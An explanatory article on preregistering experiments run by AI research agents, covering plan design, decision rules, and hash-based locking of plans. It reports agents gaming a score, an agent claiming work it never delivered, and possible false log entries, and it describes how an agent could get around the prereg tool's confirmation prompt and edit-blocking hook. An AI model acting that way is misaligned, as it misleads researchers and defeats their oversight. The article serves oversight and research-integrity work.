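# Pre-specified experiment plans for AI researchers: writing them, following them and checking the work

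## Fixed plans in research, and the proposal to have AI carry them out

A pre-specified experiment plan is a written account of what a study will test and how, finished before anyone has seen a result. Medical researchers have long worked from such plans, and psychologists and economists adopted them more widely after finding that many of their published results could not be replicated. A newer proposal extends the practice to research done by AI agents, which are AI models that can write code, run it and keep working for hours or days without supervision. People write the plan, the agent runs the experiment, and someone then checks the finished work against the plan.

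Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small set of extra training examples makes a language model less likely to falsely claim that it has finished a task. She writes a two-page plan in which she specifies the model, the two versions of the training data, the measure (the share of false claims on 500 test tasks) and the statistical test. She asks for ten training runs of each version, because a single run can come out well by luck. She gives the plan to an AI agent on Friday evening. On Monday she has several thousand lines of code, a table of numbers and a fifteen-page report. The agent states in the abstract that the extra examples work. Reading the code properly would take her a week, and repeating the runs would cost as much as the first time. She knows only her own plan well, and she has to decide how far to rely on the rest.

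Agents already produce packages of this size. In the trials reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only for logistics such as supplying credentials. Human experts who read the papers objected to, among other things, a possibly circular measure, a small and poorly justified set of training data, and a general conclusion drawn from a few experiments. A plan could have let a person review these choices before the agent spent any computing time on them.

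A fixed plan doesn't by itself prevent errors. Anthropic's model Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) under one human author's direction. All but two of the studies that called a model had a plan fixed before the first call. In one study, 384 readings were of the wrong program, because the code used a field describing the problem instead of one describing the particular instance. Every automated check passed, because each tested whether the program was identical across the experimental conditions, and every condition had the same wrong program. Claude found the mistake later in a sheet of cases for adjudication, where a program returned exactly the output that its tests supposedly rejected. A check against the program the study was meant to use would have caught the mistake at the start.

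### The basic terms

The researcher's two pages are a *plan*, which sets out the hypotheses, methods, analysis and decision rules before anyone sees a result. A decision rule specifies in advance which results will count for or against the hypothesis. If she deposits the plan with a time stamp before collecting or analysing the data, it is a *preregistration*. Some journals send the plan to reviewers and provisionally accept the paper before the results exist, which makes the paper a *registered report*. Clinical researchers also write a statistical analysis plan, a narrower document that covers the outcomes, the tests and how missing data will be handled.

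The agent is the *executor*, though a person could fill the role. The *checker* compares the work with the plan, and can be a colleague, a program or another AI model. If the researcher asked for ten runs of each version and the table is based on eight, that is a *deviation*, whether or not the report mentions it. *Conformance* is agreement between what the agent did and what the plan required. It does not imply that the result is true, because an agent can follow a bad plan perfectly.

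The missing runs are noticed because the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. A *run list* names every run that the final account must cover, including runs that fail. Each of her runs has its own *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training, so ten seeds give ten repeated measurements. Her 500 test tasks are *held-out data* if the agent has no access to them until the final test. She may also have written an *adaptation rule*, a planned response to a problem she foresaw, such as restarting a crashed run once with the same seed. Without such a rule, the agent needs an *amendment* to restart the run. An amendment is a recorded change to the plan, approved by someone with the authority to do so.

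### What preregistration was meant to curb

Preregistration began with clinical trials and later spread to other fields, as Michelle Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Psychology and behavioural economics adopted the practice later, in response to the replication crisis. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated published psychology experiments and found that 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repetitions did, with effects about half the original size. OSF Registries, a general-purpose register, now hosts over 100,000 public registrations, and more journals have begun to offer registered reports.

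The reformers wanted to prevent several faults. One is choosing the analysis after seeing the results, often known as p-hacking. For example, a researcher tries the data with and without the outliers, then tries another test, and keeps the version that reaches significance. Another is switching outcomes, as when researchers test whether a treatment reduces deaths, find no difference, and report a fall in hospital visits as though that had been the aim. The third is HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known", which means presenting a pattern found in the data as a prediction that the data confirmed. A plan guards against HARKing by separating *confirmatory* work, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from *exploratory* work, which looks for hypotheses in the data. Both are legitimate, but a surprising pattern found among hundreds of possible ones is much weaker evidence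 than a prediction that came true.

All three faults depend on *analytic flexibility*, the many defensible choices of data, metric and test that can change a result. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman gives the example of a machine learning researcher who wants to know how well one can predict the spread of a social media post from facts about its author. If she asks whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, her model can be close to 100% accurate, because very few posts do. If she asks how many re-posts each post will get, the same data and model specification explain about 35% of the variation. Either question is a fair reading of the original one, but the results suggest very different levels of predictability. Hullman doubts that fraud explains much of the trouble. People work harder on the method they have invested in, for instance by tuning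 it longer than the methods they compare it with.

Some arithmetic shows how fast the risk grows. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect to find, so the chance of avoiding one is 0.95. For twenty independent tests, the chance of avoiding a false positive in all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one is therefore

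1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A researcher who runs all twenty tests and reports the best has a 64% chance of announcing an effect that does not exist, while her readers see only one test and think the risk is 5%. Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the true figure is lower than 64% but still well above 5%. A plan can remove the problem by naming a single test, or by naming all twenty and setting a stricter threshold for each. With a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 per test, the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%.

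Searching for a good-looking result takes little time or money in computer experiments. In studies with human participants, recruitment and payment limit how many versions anyone can try. Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring (the effect of an irrelevant number on a later estimate) in language models, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion. An agent told to find an effect could try that many combinations overnight.

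Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work tends to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if researchers were selecting favorable results less often. This does not prove that preregistration caused the difference, since researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

### Experiments by agents and experiments on them

Vaccaro's own proposal covers experiments *on* AI agents, in which a language model takes the place of a human participant in, say, an economic game. She wants researchers to register the exact model version, the full prompt and the rules for handling refusals. Such a plan binds the human researcher. In experiments *by* agents, the agent makes many of these choices while it works, so the plan has to bind the agent. A study can be both kinds at once, as when an agent trains one language model and tests it with another.

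Preregistration can also be used when the AI, rather than a human, chooses the research question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave a coding agent instructions for finding a question and carrying the study through to a paper. Fujimura froze the system after a pilot, preregistered four further runs and reported all five, having added the pilot to the count through a disclosed amendment. Every run produced a complete paper without research input from a human, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a workshop, a less selective kind of academic meeting. The registration kept Fujimura from showing only the best papers but did not restrict what the agent could study.

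A plan could be worth more with an agent than with a person because an agent's commands and outputs can all be logged and checked against it. Hullman and her co-authors watched six doctoral students use a preregistration form for machine learning, and one student repeatedly raised ways to cheat, such as running the experiment before registering it, or describing one division of the data and using another. Hullman concedes that preregistration remains an honour system. Logs would make an agent's work easier to check, but developers often don't publish them. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, 83% of the systems release their code and only 38% release seeds and execution traces, the records of what the code did when it ran.

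### The argument for the proposal

The case for human planning and AI execution rests on a distinction between tasks that have clear success criteria and tasks that don't. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute credit the distinction to Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic. Research tasks range from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. At the crisp end, people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues put proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment there. At the fuzzy end, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a paper's results imply. Leike (2024) gave another example in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which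 was judging whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement goes wrong systematically, but this isn't true of all of them. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for instance, even though it is difficult to define how a bus looks.

With that distinction, the proposal comes down to a short argument:

1. People find it hard to judge open-ended research, and harder still when AI produces a great deal of it.
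2. They find it easier to compare finished work with a text that lays out what the work should have been.
3. They can put most of the judgement that an experiment needs into such a text before the work begins.
4. An agent can carry out the text as written.
5. So people can delegate experiments and still check them, at a cost they can afford.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be harder to judge than human research. Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that survive will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals. Reviewers with many papers to check will also hurry.

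The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about part of the field. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that tries to improve a single number, "normal science" with experiments and testable predictions, and conceptual research, which people can judge mostly just by thinking about it. He thinks humanity has a fairly good record of judging normal science, and that much of alignment research belongs in that category. Normal science is where a researcher can most easily write down an experiment in advance, but it is also where her judgement of the finished work was already most reliable, so the plan would help there mainly by saving her time.

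In the 2024 talk, Leike claimed that evaluating work is easier than producing it, for alignment research in particular. But about eighteen months later, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) called automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task and reported little progress on such tasks. Neither statement settles whether comparing work with a plan is easier than judging it without one. The comparison is easy for some items, such as the number of runs, and less easy for an instruction like "tune both methods equally well". The alignment researcher Jacob Pfau, in a comment in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, disputes that long coding tasks are crisp at all.

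The claim that a researcher's judgement can be written into the plan also needs evidence. Working from a plan takes at least as much judgement, but the researcher has to use it before anyone knows which choice will make the result look better. She also has to foresee the choices that matter, because the agent will make any she leaves out.

Agents clearly have much of the skill needed to carry out a plan. Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and that Claude could run standard procedures such as evaluations and fine-tuning mostly on its own. But only records of agents' conduct can show whether they keep to the plan when it becomes inconvenient. Even if every premise holds, the researcher with the fifteen-page report learns only that the agent ran her experiment, and whether the experiment could answer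 her question still depends on the two-page plan.

### Who has proposed what

Few people have argued for the whole arrangement, in which people write the plan, an agent carries it out and a checker compares the work with the plan. Waks and Glocker (2026) come closest in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. A human approves their "study contracts", and a program then compares each contract with the record of what the agent ran. Others have built parts of the arrangement. The automated researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) must submit a paper without results, which is frozen before training starts, but they write that paper themselves. The coding agent in *PaperClaw* (2026), a system for autonomous research, writes and runs code until it has a machine-readable record of results for a single preregistered hypothesis.

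An earlier suggestion from within AI safety aimed instead to reduce publication bias, the habit of writing up only the experiments that worked. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a public registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result, much as registered reports do. A record of failures would save others from repeating them. AI's role in his scheme is to read the results, since automated researchers might one day digest thousands of small negative results that no person could get through.

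Scher then concluded that the registry was probably not worthwhile. He argued that a failed experiment tells others little unless they trust that the researchers were competent, so the registry would need reviewers, and the people qualified to review might have better uses for their time. Companies would keep some of their work private. A researcher who had registered a study and then found something dangerous to publish would reveal part of the finding by not reporting it. He preferred small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

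The main alternative to fixing the plan is fixing how the results are scored. Leike suggests that where research is hard to evaluate, people could write a rubric, let automated researchers optimise against it, and refine it until it becomes hard to game. Anthropic tried a version of this with nine agents, which worked on training a strong model from a weaker model's labels. In five days and for about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Nobody had to specify their methods in advance. But the agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and its researchers now see designing evaluations as the main bottleneck.

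## Writing a plan that can be followed and checked

An agent should be able to carry out a plan without guessing what the researcher meant, and a checker should be able to compare each part of the plan with a record of the work. The invented plan below is for testing whether a training method makes a language model less likely to cave to users' false beliefs. A model caves when it endorses a false claim, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, because the user believes it. The method adds practice dialogues to the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In these dialogues, an assistant politely keeps to the correct answer.

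Plan for the caving experiment (invented)

1. Question and widest claim. Do the practice dialogues lower the caving rate of model M, checkpoint 3? The report may claim a lower rate for this checkpoint on multiple-choice questions like those in the test file, and nothing wider.
2. Data and splits. Both arms train on file T. The treatment arm adds file P, with 2,000 practice dialogues, and the control arm adds file N, with 2,000 ordinary dialogues of the same total length. The test file holds 500 questions about facts that do not come up in T, P or N. The agent receives it only after all training has ended.
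3. Arms. Control and treatment differ only in files N and P. All other settings come from one configuration file.
4. Metric. In each test question the user states a belief in one wrong option out of four. The caving rate is the percentage of the 500 questions on which the model chooses that option. The model answers each question once, at temperature 0 (always giving its most likely answer). Refusals and unreadable answers count as caving.
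5. Run list. Seeds 1 to 12 in each arm, 24 runs in all.
6. Exclusions and failed runs. The analysis includes every completed run. A run that never produces a final model counts as failed and stays on the list. If either arm has fewer than 10 completed runs, the result is inconclusive.
7. Test. Subtract the treatment arm's mean caving rate from the control arm's. Compute a 95% confidence interval for the difference by Welch's method, using one rate per run.
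8. Decision rule. The method succeeds if the whole interval is at or above 5 percentage points, and fails if the whole interval is below 5. Any other result is inconclusive.
9. Required files. For each run, the settings, training log, final model and all 500 answers. For the study, a table with 24 rows, the analysis code and its output.
10. Adaptation rules. If a machine fault stops a run, the agent may restart it once from the beginning with the same seed, and must keep both logs. Any other change needs an amendment.
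11. Approval. The researcher approves the plan and any amendment. The agent may propose amendments.

The full version would have the data files, the configuration file and the exact prompts attached.

Waks and Glocker's study contract divides much the same material into eight parts, C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π).

| Part | Contents | In the caving plan |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Question and widest claim | One checkpoint, one type of question |
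| D | Identity of the data | Training files and 500 test questions |
| A | Arms | Control and treatment |
| M | Metrics and decision rules | Caving rate, interval, 5-point rule |
| R | Expected runs | 24 runs |
| O | Evidence the agent must supply | Logs, models, answers, analysis code |
| H | Authority and approval | The researcher |
| Π | Permitted adaptations | One restart after a machine fault |

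Exclusions have no letter of their own, though they affect both the run list and the metric. The agent may read the contract and propose a new version. The history of the work goes into a separate record that refers to the contract, so the approved text stays the same while the work goes on.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) includes a similar contract for agents that analyse brain scans. The contract permits a range of analyses instead of a single one, limits the number of cycles of work and review, and lists the conditions under which the agent must turn to a human.

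### What vaguer wording would allow

Suppose the researcher had asked only whether the method "reduces sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agent could have measured flattery instead of false beliefs. It could also have run the experiment she had in mind and then concluded that the method makes language models more honest. Waks and Glocker guard against such broad conclusions by having a human approve in advance the strongest claim a study may make. In their example, a study with no validation at an outside site can support a claim about a benchmark but not about several sites.

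For the data, a vague plan might say "evaluate on held-out questions". The agent could then split one file of questions at random, so that the same false belief appeared in both the training and test questions, worded differently. It could also decide how many questions were enough. *On ML Experiments* describes how a practitioner gave Claude Code a paper to replicate with only high-level specifications. The agent mostly monitored training and validation loss (the model's prediction error). The practitioner thought the validation sample was too small and concluded that researchers have to specify evaluations explicitly.

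"Compare with the baseline" is just as loose. The agent could use the original model as the baseline, and any difference might then come from the extra training rather than the content of the dialogues, so the control arm gets 2,000 ordinary dialogues. *LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a missing control can hide. Earlier papers had found that language models that run some of their layers twice outperform standard models of the same size that use the same amount of computation, but those comparisons had also changed the shape of the network. Tian and colleagues built a control with the new shape and no repeated layers. The model with repeated layers had a test loss 6.3 units lower than the standard model, and the control's was 7.0 units lower, so they found no measurable benefit from the repetition. The researchers worked with AI agents under criteria registered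 in advance, and they published the record of all 482 runs.

Even "use the same settings" is ambiguous. If the treatment arm ran out of memory, an agent might halve that arm's batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. Waks and Glocker point out that this seemingly minor engineering change can alter how training proceeds, so the contract has to state whether it is allowed.

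The metric leaves the agent the most room for choice. An agent told to "measure how often the model caves" could count only the questions that the model answers correctly when nobody pushes back. This is sensible, but the denominator then differs from run to run. The agent could also exclude refusals, and then a method that taught the model to refuse half the questions might appear to have stopped it from caving.

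Vaccaro designed her preregistration template for experiments on AI agents to cover such choices. It includes the rules for refusals, the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4"), sampling settings, and limits on tokens, time and retries. Researchers using it record every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording can shift the results. If a second model grades the answers, they also specify its version and prompt. The caving experiment doesn't need a grading model, because a program can read which option the model chose.

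The template also has a field for the history of pilot tests, which the caving plan lacks. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have picked the prompt that gave the expected pattern. Vaccaro doesn't regard this as misconduct, but readers need to know about it. In the caving experiment, the researcher should disclose how many sets of practice dialogues she tried on model M before settling on file P.

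A plan that says "Run several seeds per arm and exclude failures" would let the agent train fifteen models and report twelve. The agent could also decide that a run with a strange result had failed. If the control arm averages 30%, eight treatment runs come out at 20% and the other four at 35%, the treatment mean is 25%, which is 5 points below the control. Excluding the four runs at 35% would double the difference to 10 points. In Waks and Glocker's example with 24 jobs, the record must account for all 24 even if only 20 succeed, and a retry doesn't add to the total. Researchers decide in advance how to treat missing results, so not every average has to be divided by 24. In the caving plan, the averages cover only completed runs, with a minimum of ten per arm.

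If a plan says only "save the results", an agent could hand over a summary table without anything a checker could use to recompute it. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to produce an implementation. It replied that the code and output folders were empty and that it was starting from scratch, but it delivered no code. The reply passed a check that it contained some text, and the problem was caught only when a second check, that files had changed, failed. Waks and Glocker have the researcher mark whether a program or a human must check each piece of evidence and whether anyone may waive it. A waiver can require a narrower claim.

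The instruction "fix problems as they arise" would allow the agent to lower the learning rate only in the arm where training became unstable. Vaccaro's template permits such changes if the researcher has written down the trigger and the response beforehand, such as adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. "Ask me about major changes" leaves the agent to judge which changes are major. The agent might also take a casual "sounds good" in a chat as consent, which Waks and Glocker do not accept as approval.

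### The test and the decision rule

"Check whether the difference is significant" does not tell the agent what to count as one observation. Each arm produces 12 × 500 = 6,000 answers, and an agent could treat them all as independent. They are not, because the 500 answers from one run come from the same trained model and share whatever luck went into its training. The plan therefore requires one rate per run. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how much the rates vary between runs:

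standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation between runs in an arm and n is the number of runs. If s is 3 percentage points in both arms, the standard error is √(9/12 + 9/12) ≈ 1.22 points. The 95% interval then extends about 2.5 points either side of the measured difference.

Suppose the caving rate is 30% in the control arm and 23% in the treatment arm. The interval for the 7-point drop runs from about 4.5 to 9.5 points, so the result is inconclusive. If the agent instead pools the same 12,000 answers, the interval narrows to about 5.4 to 8.6 points and the result counts as a success.

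Tian and colleagues used the same formula to set a threshold of two standard errors, and treated any smaller difference as noise. They trained several models with three seeds and estimated the spread between runs separately for two optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. One optimizer's results varied about twice as much as the other's, so with three seeds per model the threshold was 2.1 units for the first and 1.0 for the second. A single threshold would have been too strict for one optimizer or too lenient for the other.

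A decision rule can contain a number and still be ambiguous. For example, "success if caving falls by at least 5 points, p < 0.05" could require a measured fall of at least 5 points that differs significantly from zero, or it could require the test to show that the true fall is at least 5 points. If the measured fall is 6 points with an interval from 3.5 to 8.5, the method succeeds on the first reading but not on the second, because the interval includes values below 5. An agent that wanted a positive result could choose the first reading and sincerely believe it had followed the rule.

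Researchers can prevent this by writing the rule so that a program can apply it. Lakens and DeBruine (2020), in *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable*, tried this on an older experiment in which DeBruine had tested whether people behave more generously in a money game towards partners whose faces resemble their own. The experiment measured two behaviours, trusting a partner and repaying a partner's trust. The original article reported an effect only on trusting and concluded that resemblance can increase generous behaviour. Readers had to infer that one effect out of two was enough to support the prediction, and they could not tell what result would have counted against it.

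In the new version, a structured text file lists the criteria, each made up of a result, a comparison and a value to compare the result with. Logical rules combine these criteria into one of three verdicts: corroborated, falsified or inconclusive. Lakens and DeBruine set 0.2 as the smallest effect that matters. The prediction is corroborated if, for either measure, the interval's lower end is above 0 and its upper end is above 0.2. It is falsified if the upper ends for both measures are below 0.2. The interval was 0.02 to 0.98 for trust and −0.51 to 0.43 for repayment, so the program returned "corroborated".

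In a slightly simplified form of their notation, the decision rule of the caving plan would be:

```
"criteria": [
  {"id": "low",  "result": "conf.int[1]", "operator": ">=", "comparator": 5},
  {"id": "high", "result": "conf.int[2]", "operator": ">=", "comparator": 5}
],
"corroboration": "low",
"falsification": "!high"
```

Here "conf.int[1]" and "conf.int[2]" are the lower and upper ends of the interval, and the exclamation mark means "not". If neither rule is met, the verdict is "inconclusive". Another rule would have to check for the minimum of ten completed runs. The agent still produces the numbers, but the verdict no longer depends on how it interprets them.

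Lakens and DeBruine acknowledge that their format can't make a prediction sensible. An exact criterion can also be weaker than it sounds. Under their own rule, "corroborated" does not mean that the effect is large enough to care about, because the interval for trust includes many values below 0.2. The rule in the caving plan is stricter, and the researcher should find out how strict before she starts 24 training runs. Lakens and DeBruine's software can generate artificial data, run the planned analysis on them many times and count the verdicts. With a spread of 3 points between runs, she would find that a method that truly lowers caving by 7.5 points passes the rule only about half the time. She could then add seeds or relax the rule before she has any results that might bias her choice.

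Writing criteria like these takes some programming and a lot of thought. Some researchers will find they can't say which results would count against their idea. Lakens and DeBruine consider this a benefit, because the researcher learns that the idea isn't ready for a confirmatory test.

### How specific researchers' plans are

Human researchers often leave their plans vague, even when they register them publicly. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 plans, most of them from psychology. Of these, 53 followed a form with little guidance and 52 followed one with 26 detailed questions. Each plan got a mark from 0 to 3 on each of 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. For outliers, for example, a plan got 0 if it had no rule, 1 if the rule was too loose to reproduce, 2 if it defined both what an outlier was and what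 to do with it, and 3 if it also stated explicitly that the researchers would use no other method.

The median score was 0.57 for the loose form and 0.81 for the detailed one. The best plan averaged 1.47, just under half the maximum. About 85% of the plans on the loose form and 58% of those on the detailed form had no rule for outliers. Two scorers independently counted the hypotheses in each plan and agreed on the number only 14% of the time. If trained readers can't agree on how many predictions a plan contains, a checker is unlikely to be able to tell whether an agent tested them all.

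The marking was strict. Plans could score only 0 or 3 on some choices, and every plan scored 0 for not expressly ruling out a different main outcome, which many authors would have thought too obvious to write down. The researchers had also chosen their own forms, and staff had checked the detailed ones for completeness, so the form may not explain the whole difference. Still, the detailed form did best where it included a direct question. Only 2% of its users failed to give any criterion for drawing conclusions, compared with 85% of those who used the loose form. This supports giving every field of a plan its own heading, as in the caving example. Bakker also recommends numbering each hypothesis and tying it to its own measure, analysis and criterion.

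### How much detail to give

*In Praise of Moderation* (Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) argues that economists should keep their plans short instead of adding detail everywhere. Duflo and colleagues looked at 25 plans from the American Economic Association's register of randomised trials, which ranged from one page to thirty. In their experience, working through every contingency takes time that researchers need for more urgent tasks, such as testing the survey before fieldwork begins. Field experiments can last for years, during which partners change their minds and data turn out to be missing, so even a very long plan may not anticipate what happens. Long plans also make the main hypotheses harder to find, because readers have limited attention. Duflo and colleagues advise researchers to name the key outcomes and tests, admit what they don't yet know, and treat the plan as a record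 of intentions, not a binding contract.

Some of these drawbacks are smaller for an experiment like the one on caving, which takes days and doesn't depend on a government agency that might withdraw halfway through. The argument about attention still applies, since a person who has to check thirty pages will skim them. But economists can treat the plan as a record of intentions because the people who fill its gaps are the ones who wrote it. An agent fills them without knowing what the researcher cared about, and she may never learn that there was a choice to make. Duflo and colleagues want more detail where researchers could measure an outcome in several ways, or where someone involved has a stake in the result. Most machine learning experiments meet the first condition, and an agent may meet the second if training has taught it to produce work that people approve of.

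Some evidence suggests that checkers overlook what a specification leaves open. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, AI auditors read 110 faulty programs, and the first three groups of auditors never flagged 57 of them. Two raters judged that 44 of those 57 had faults in behaviour the specification had not settled. The raters were AI models, one of them the agent that ran the study, and they made this judgement after seeing the results. Over a larger set of readings, however, the auditors flagged 43 of the 68 programs that both raters judged to have this kind of fault.

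A workable compromise is to fix a choice if two reasonable ways of making it could lead to different verdicts, and to leave the rest to the agent. The plan would then specify how to treat refusals, but not what to name the log files unless a program has to find them. If the researcher can't decide between options, she can list them along with the information that will settle the choice, as Duflo and colleagues suggest. Or she can run them all, as Vaccaro recommends to critics who object that any single prompt or model is an arbitrary choice. To do this, she registers a set of prompts and models with a rule for combining the results, and then reports every result.

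### Whether a complete plan is already the code

One could object that writing a plan detailed enough to leave the agent no important choices amounts to writing the program. The researcher would then have done the agent's work herself and still not have code that a computer can run.

This is largely right for the statistical analysis, which is a reason to write that part as code from the start. A script for the caving experiment needs perhaps thirty lines. It removes any doubt about what "Welch's method, one rate per run" means, and she can test it on artificial data before any real results exist. An AI model can write the script, as long as someone reads it.

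The objection is weaker for the rest of the experiment. Training and testing 24 models may take thousands of lines of code, and the plan picks out the few that can affect the verdict. A program also doesn't separately state its purpose, so it can run without error on the wrong material, as happened in the audit study. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem of selection either. Vaccaro notes that it lets others reproduce the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

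This adds some work, because someone also has to check that the code matches the written plan. If the researcher has to read every line to do so, she has saved little work by delegating. The plan therefore works best where she can check its items from records, such as the settings and seeds of each run, without following the logic of the whole program.

### Whether AI may draft the plan

Waks and Glocker let agents draft a contract and propose changes, but reserve approval for an authenticated human. This division of labour is practical because much of the time a thorough plan takes goes on routine work, such as listing settings, adding rules for crashes and spotting undefined terms. An AI model can do that work in minutes, which weakens Duflo and colleagues' complaint about how much of the researcher's time a plan takes. Plans written by an AI model can also be strict enough for hypotheses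 to fail. In the audit study, which Claude designed, five of the registered hypotheses failed under the study's own rules.

But an approver may sign a fluent twelve-page draft without thinking through the choices in it, and the plan would then record the agent's judgement instead of the approver's. Waks and Glocker raise a related worry about agents whose developers score them on how many approved claims they produce. Such an agent could propose narrow studies whose criteria are trivially easy to meet. In the caving experiment, it might suggest test questions so simple that almost any extra training would help, and the study would still pass every later check.

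It is safer for the researcher to write the question, the arms, the metric and the decision rule herself, and let the model fill in the remaining fields. Waks and Glocker's software labels each field of a specification as explicit, inferred or missing, so a reviewer can go straight to the entries that no human supplied. Bakker suggests having a colleague score the draft before data collection starts. Another easy test is to give the draft to two AI agents that have no contact with each other, ask each to write the code, and compare the programs. The plan is still ambiguous wherever the programs differ in a way that could change the verdict.

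## Locking the plan and tying it to the code that runs

Suppose the researcher approves the caving plan on Friday and deposits it with a time stamp, but the agent is still using a configuration file it generated from Thursday's draft, in which the control arm had no ordinary dialogues. Over the weekend it trains all 24 models from that file. On Monday the researcher can prove that her plan predates every result, but the agent has run a different experiment from the one she approved.

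Waks and Glocker use the term "binding drift" for cases where a person authorises one version of a study, but a late edit or a compiler (here, a program that turns the plan into settings for each run) causes the machine to execute another. This can happen without bad faith. The same file often holds folder paths, which an agent has to adjust, and the arms and metrics, which it must not change. Printing the plan's identifier in the final report doesn't help if nothing connected the plan to the program that ran.

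### From the approved text to the recorded answers

Researchers can use cryptographic hashes to tie a plan to the code that runs. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Constructing a second file with the same hash is impractical.

When a human approves a study, Waks and Glocker's software stores a hash covering the plan, the compiler version and the list of what the computing platform supports. If any of these changes later, the approval lapses. After approval, the compiler produces a separate contract for each run, and the run's records refer to that contract. In the caving experiment, such a chain would have five links.

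| Link | What matching hashes prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plan | The text is the one the researcher approved | Whether anyone ran the experiment beforehand |
| Configuration | The settings have not changed since the compiler produced them | Whether the settings mean the same as the plan |
| Code | The code is the version someone approved | Whether the code does what the plan describes |
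| Runs | The record of each run names the approved code, settings and data | Whether the machine used them, and whether there were other runs |
| Logs and answers | The files have not changed since the machine saved them | Whether they were accurate when saved |

The plan and the configuration are different files with different hashes, so comparing the hashes can't show that the files agree. If the compiler treats "seeds 1 to 12" as a range that stops before its last number, as ranges do in Python, each arm gets 11 runs instead of 12, and every hash in the chain still matches. Hashes would not have exposed the wrong-program mistake in Claude's audit study either. Someone has to test the compiler and read the code, or at least the part that can affect the verdict.

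The last link has a similar weakness. If an agent writes "seed 7 completed" in the log of a run that crashed, the hash only guarantees that nobody has altered the false line since.

### Fixing the date

The free program *prereg* (version 0.7.0, released in November 2026) handles the first link. Its freeze command hashes the whole plan, records the hash with the time and the project's current version, and makes the file read-only. The researcher can freeze other files along with the plan, such as the configuration file and the analysis script. The program accepts only files inside the project, where the agent could read them, so she should keep the 500 test questions elsewhere and can write their hash into the plan instead.

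Most software projects already keep a dated history of every change, but whoever controls the project can rewrite that history. So *prereg* also sends the plan's hash to an outside service, which enters it in the Bitcoin blockchain, usually within a few hours. The plan itself stays private. The author must have written the plan by the date of the Bitcoin block.

The program protects its log of later notes in a similar way. The first entry contains the hash of the plan, and each later entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone deletes or rewords an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The hashes can't reveal that the final entry was deleted, because no later entry refers to it, so a separate file records the number of entries. Someone could change that number too, and then only the project's history would reveal the deletion.

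None of this proves that the plan came before the experiment. Someone could still run the experiment first and freeze a plan afterwards, as a student in Hullman's study suggested, and according to the documentation of *prereg*, nothing can rule this out. If the project keeps a ledger of its runs, the program won't let the author claim that nothing had run when the ledger contains a run, but it can't detect runs missing from the ledger.

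The researcher can withhold the practice dialogues and the computing budget from the agent until she has frozen the plan, so the agent can't run the experiment early. A journal has no such control over her, so her readers still have to trust that she didn't run it early herself.

### Who can change the plan and the records

An agent that can edit the approved plan or the record of its approval can make any result appear to follow the plan. Waks and Glocker say the agent must also be unable to edit the recorded observations or the answer key of any test. In an audit of their own software, they set out to try 14 unauthorised actions. The software refused 11, and the audit never reached the other three, so they claim protection only for the routes they tested.

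Some safeguards stop accidents but not a determined agent. Before *prereg* submits a public registration, it normally asks a person to type a phrase at the terminal. According to its documentation, an agent could get around this by faking a terminal or by using the researcher's access token to contact the registry directly. The documentation recommends keeping the token in a password manager that asks for a fingerprint or password each time. An add-on for Claude Code blocks the agent from changing a frozen plan with its normal editing tools, but if the agent uses a shell command, the add-on only reports the change afterwards.

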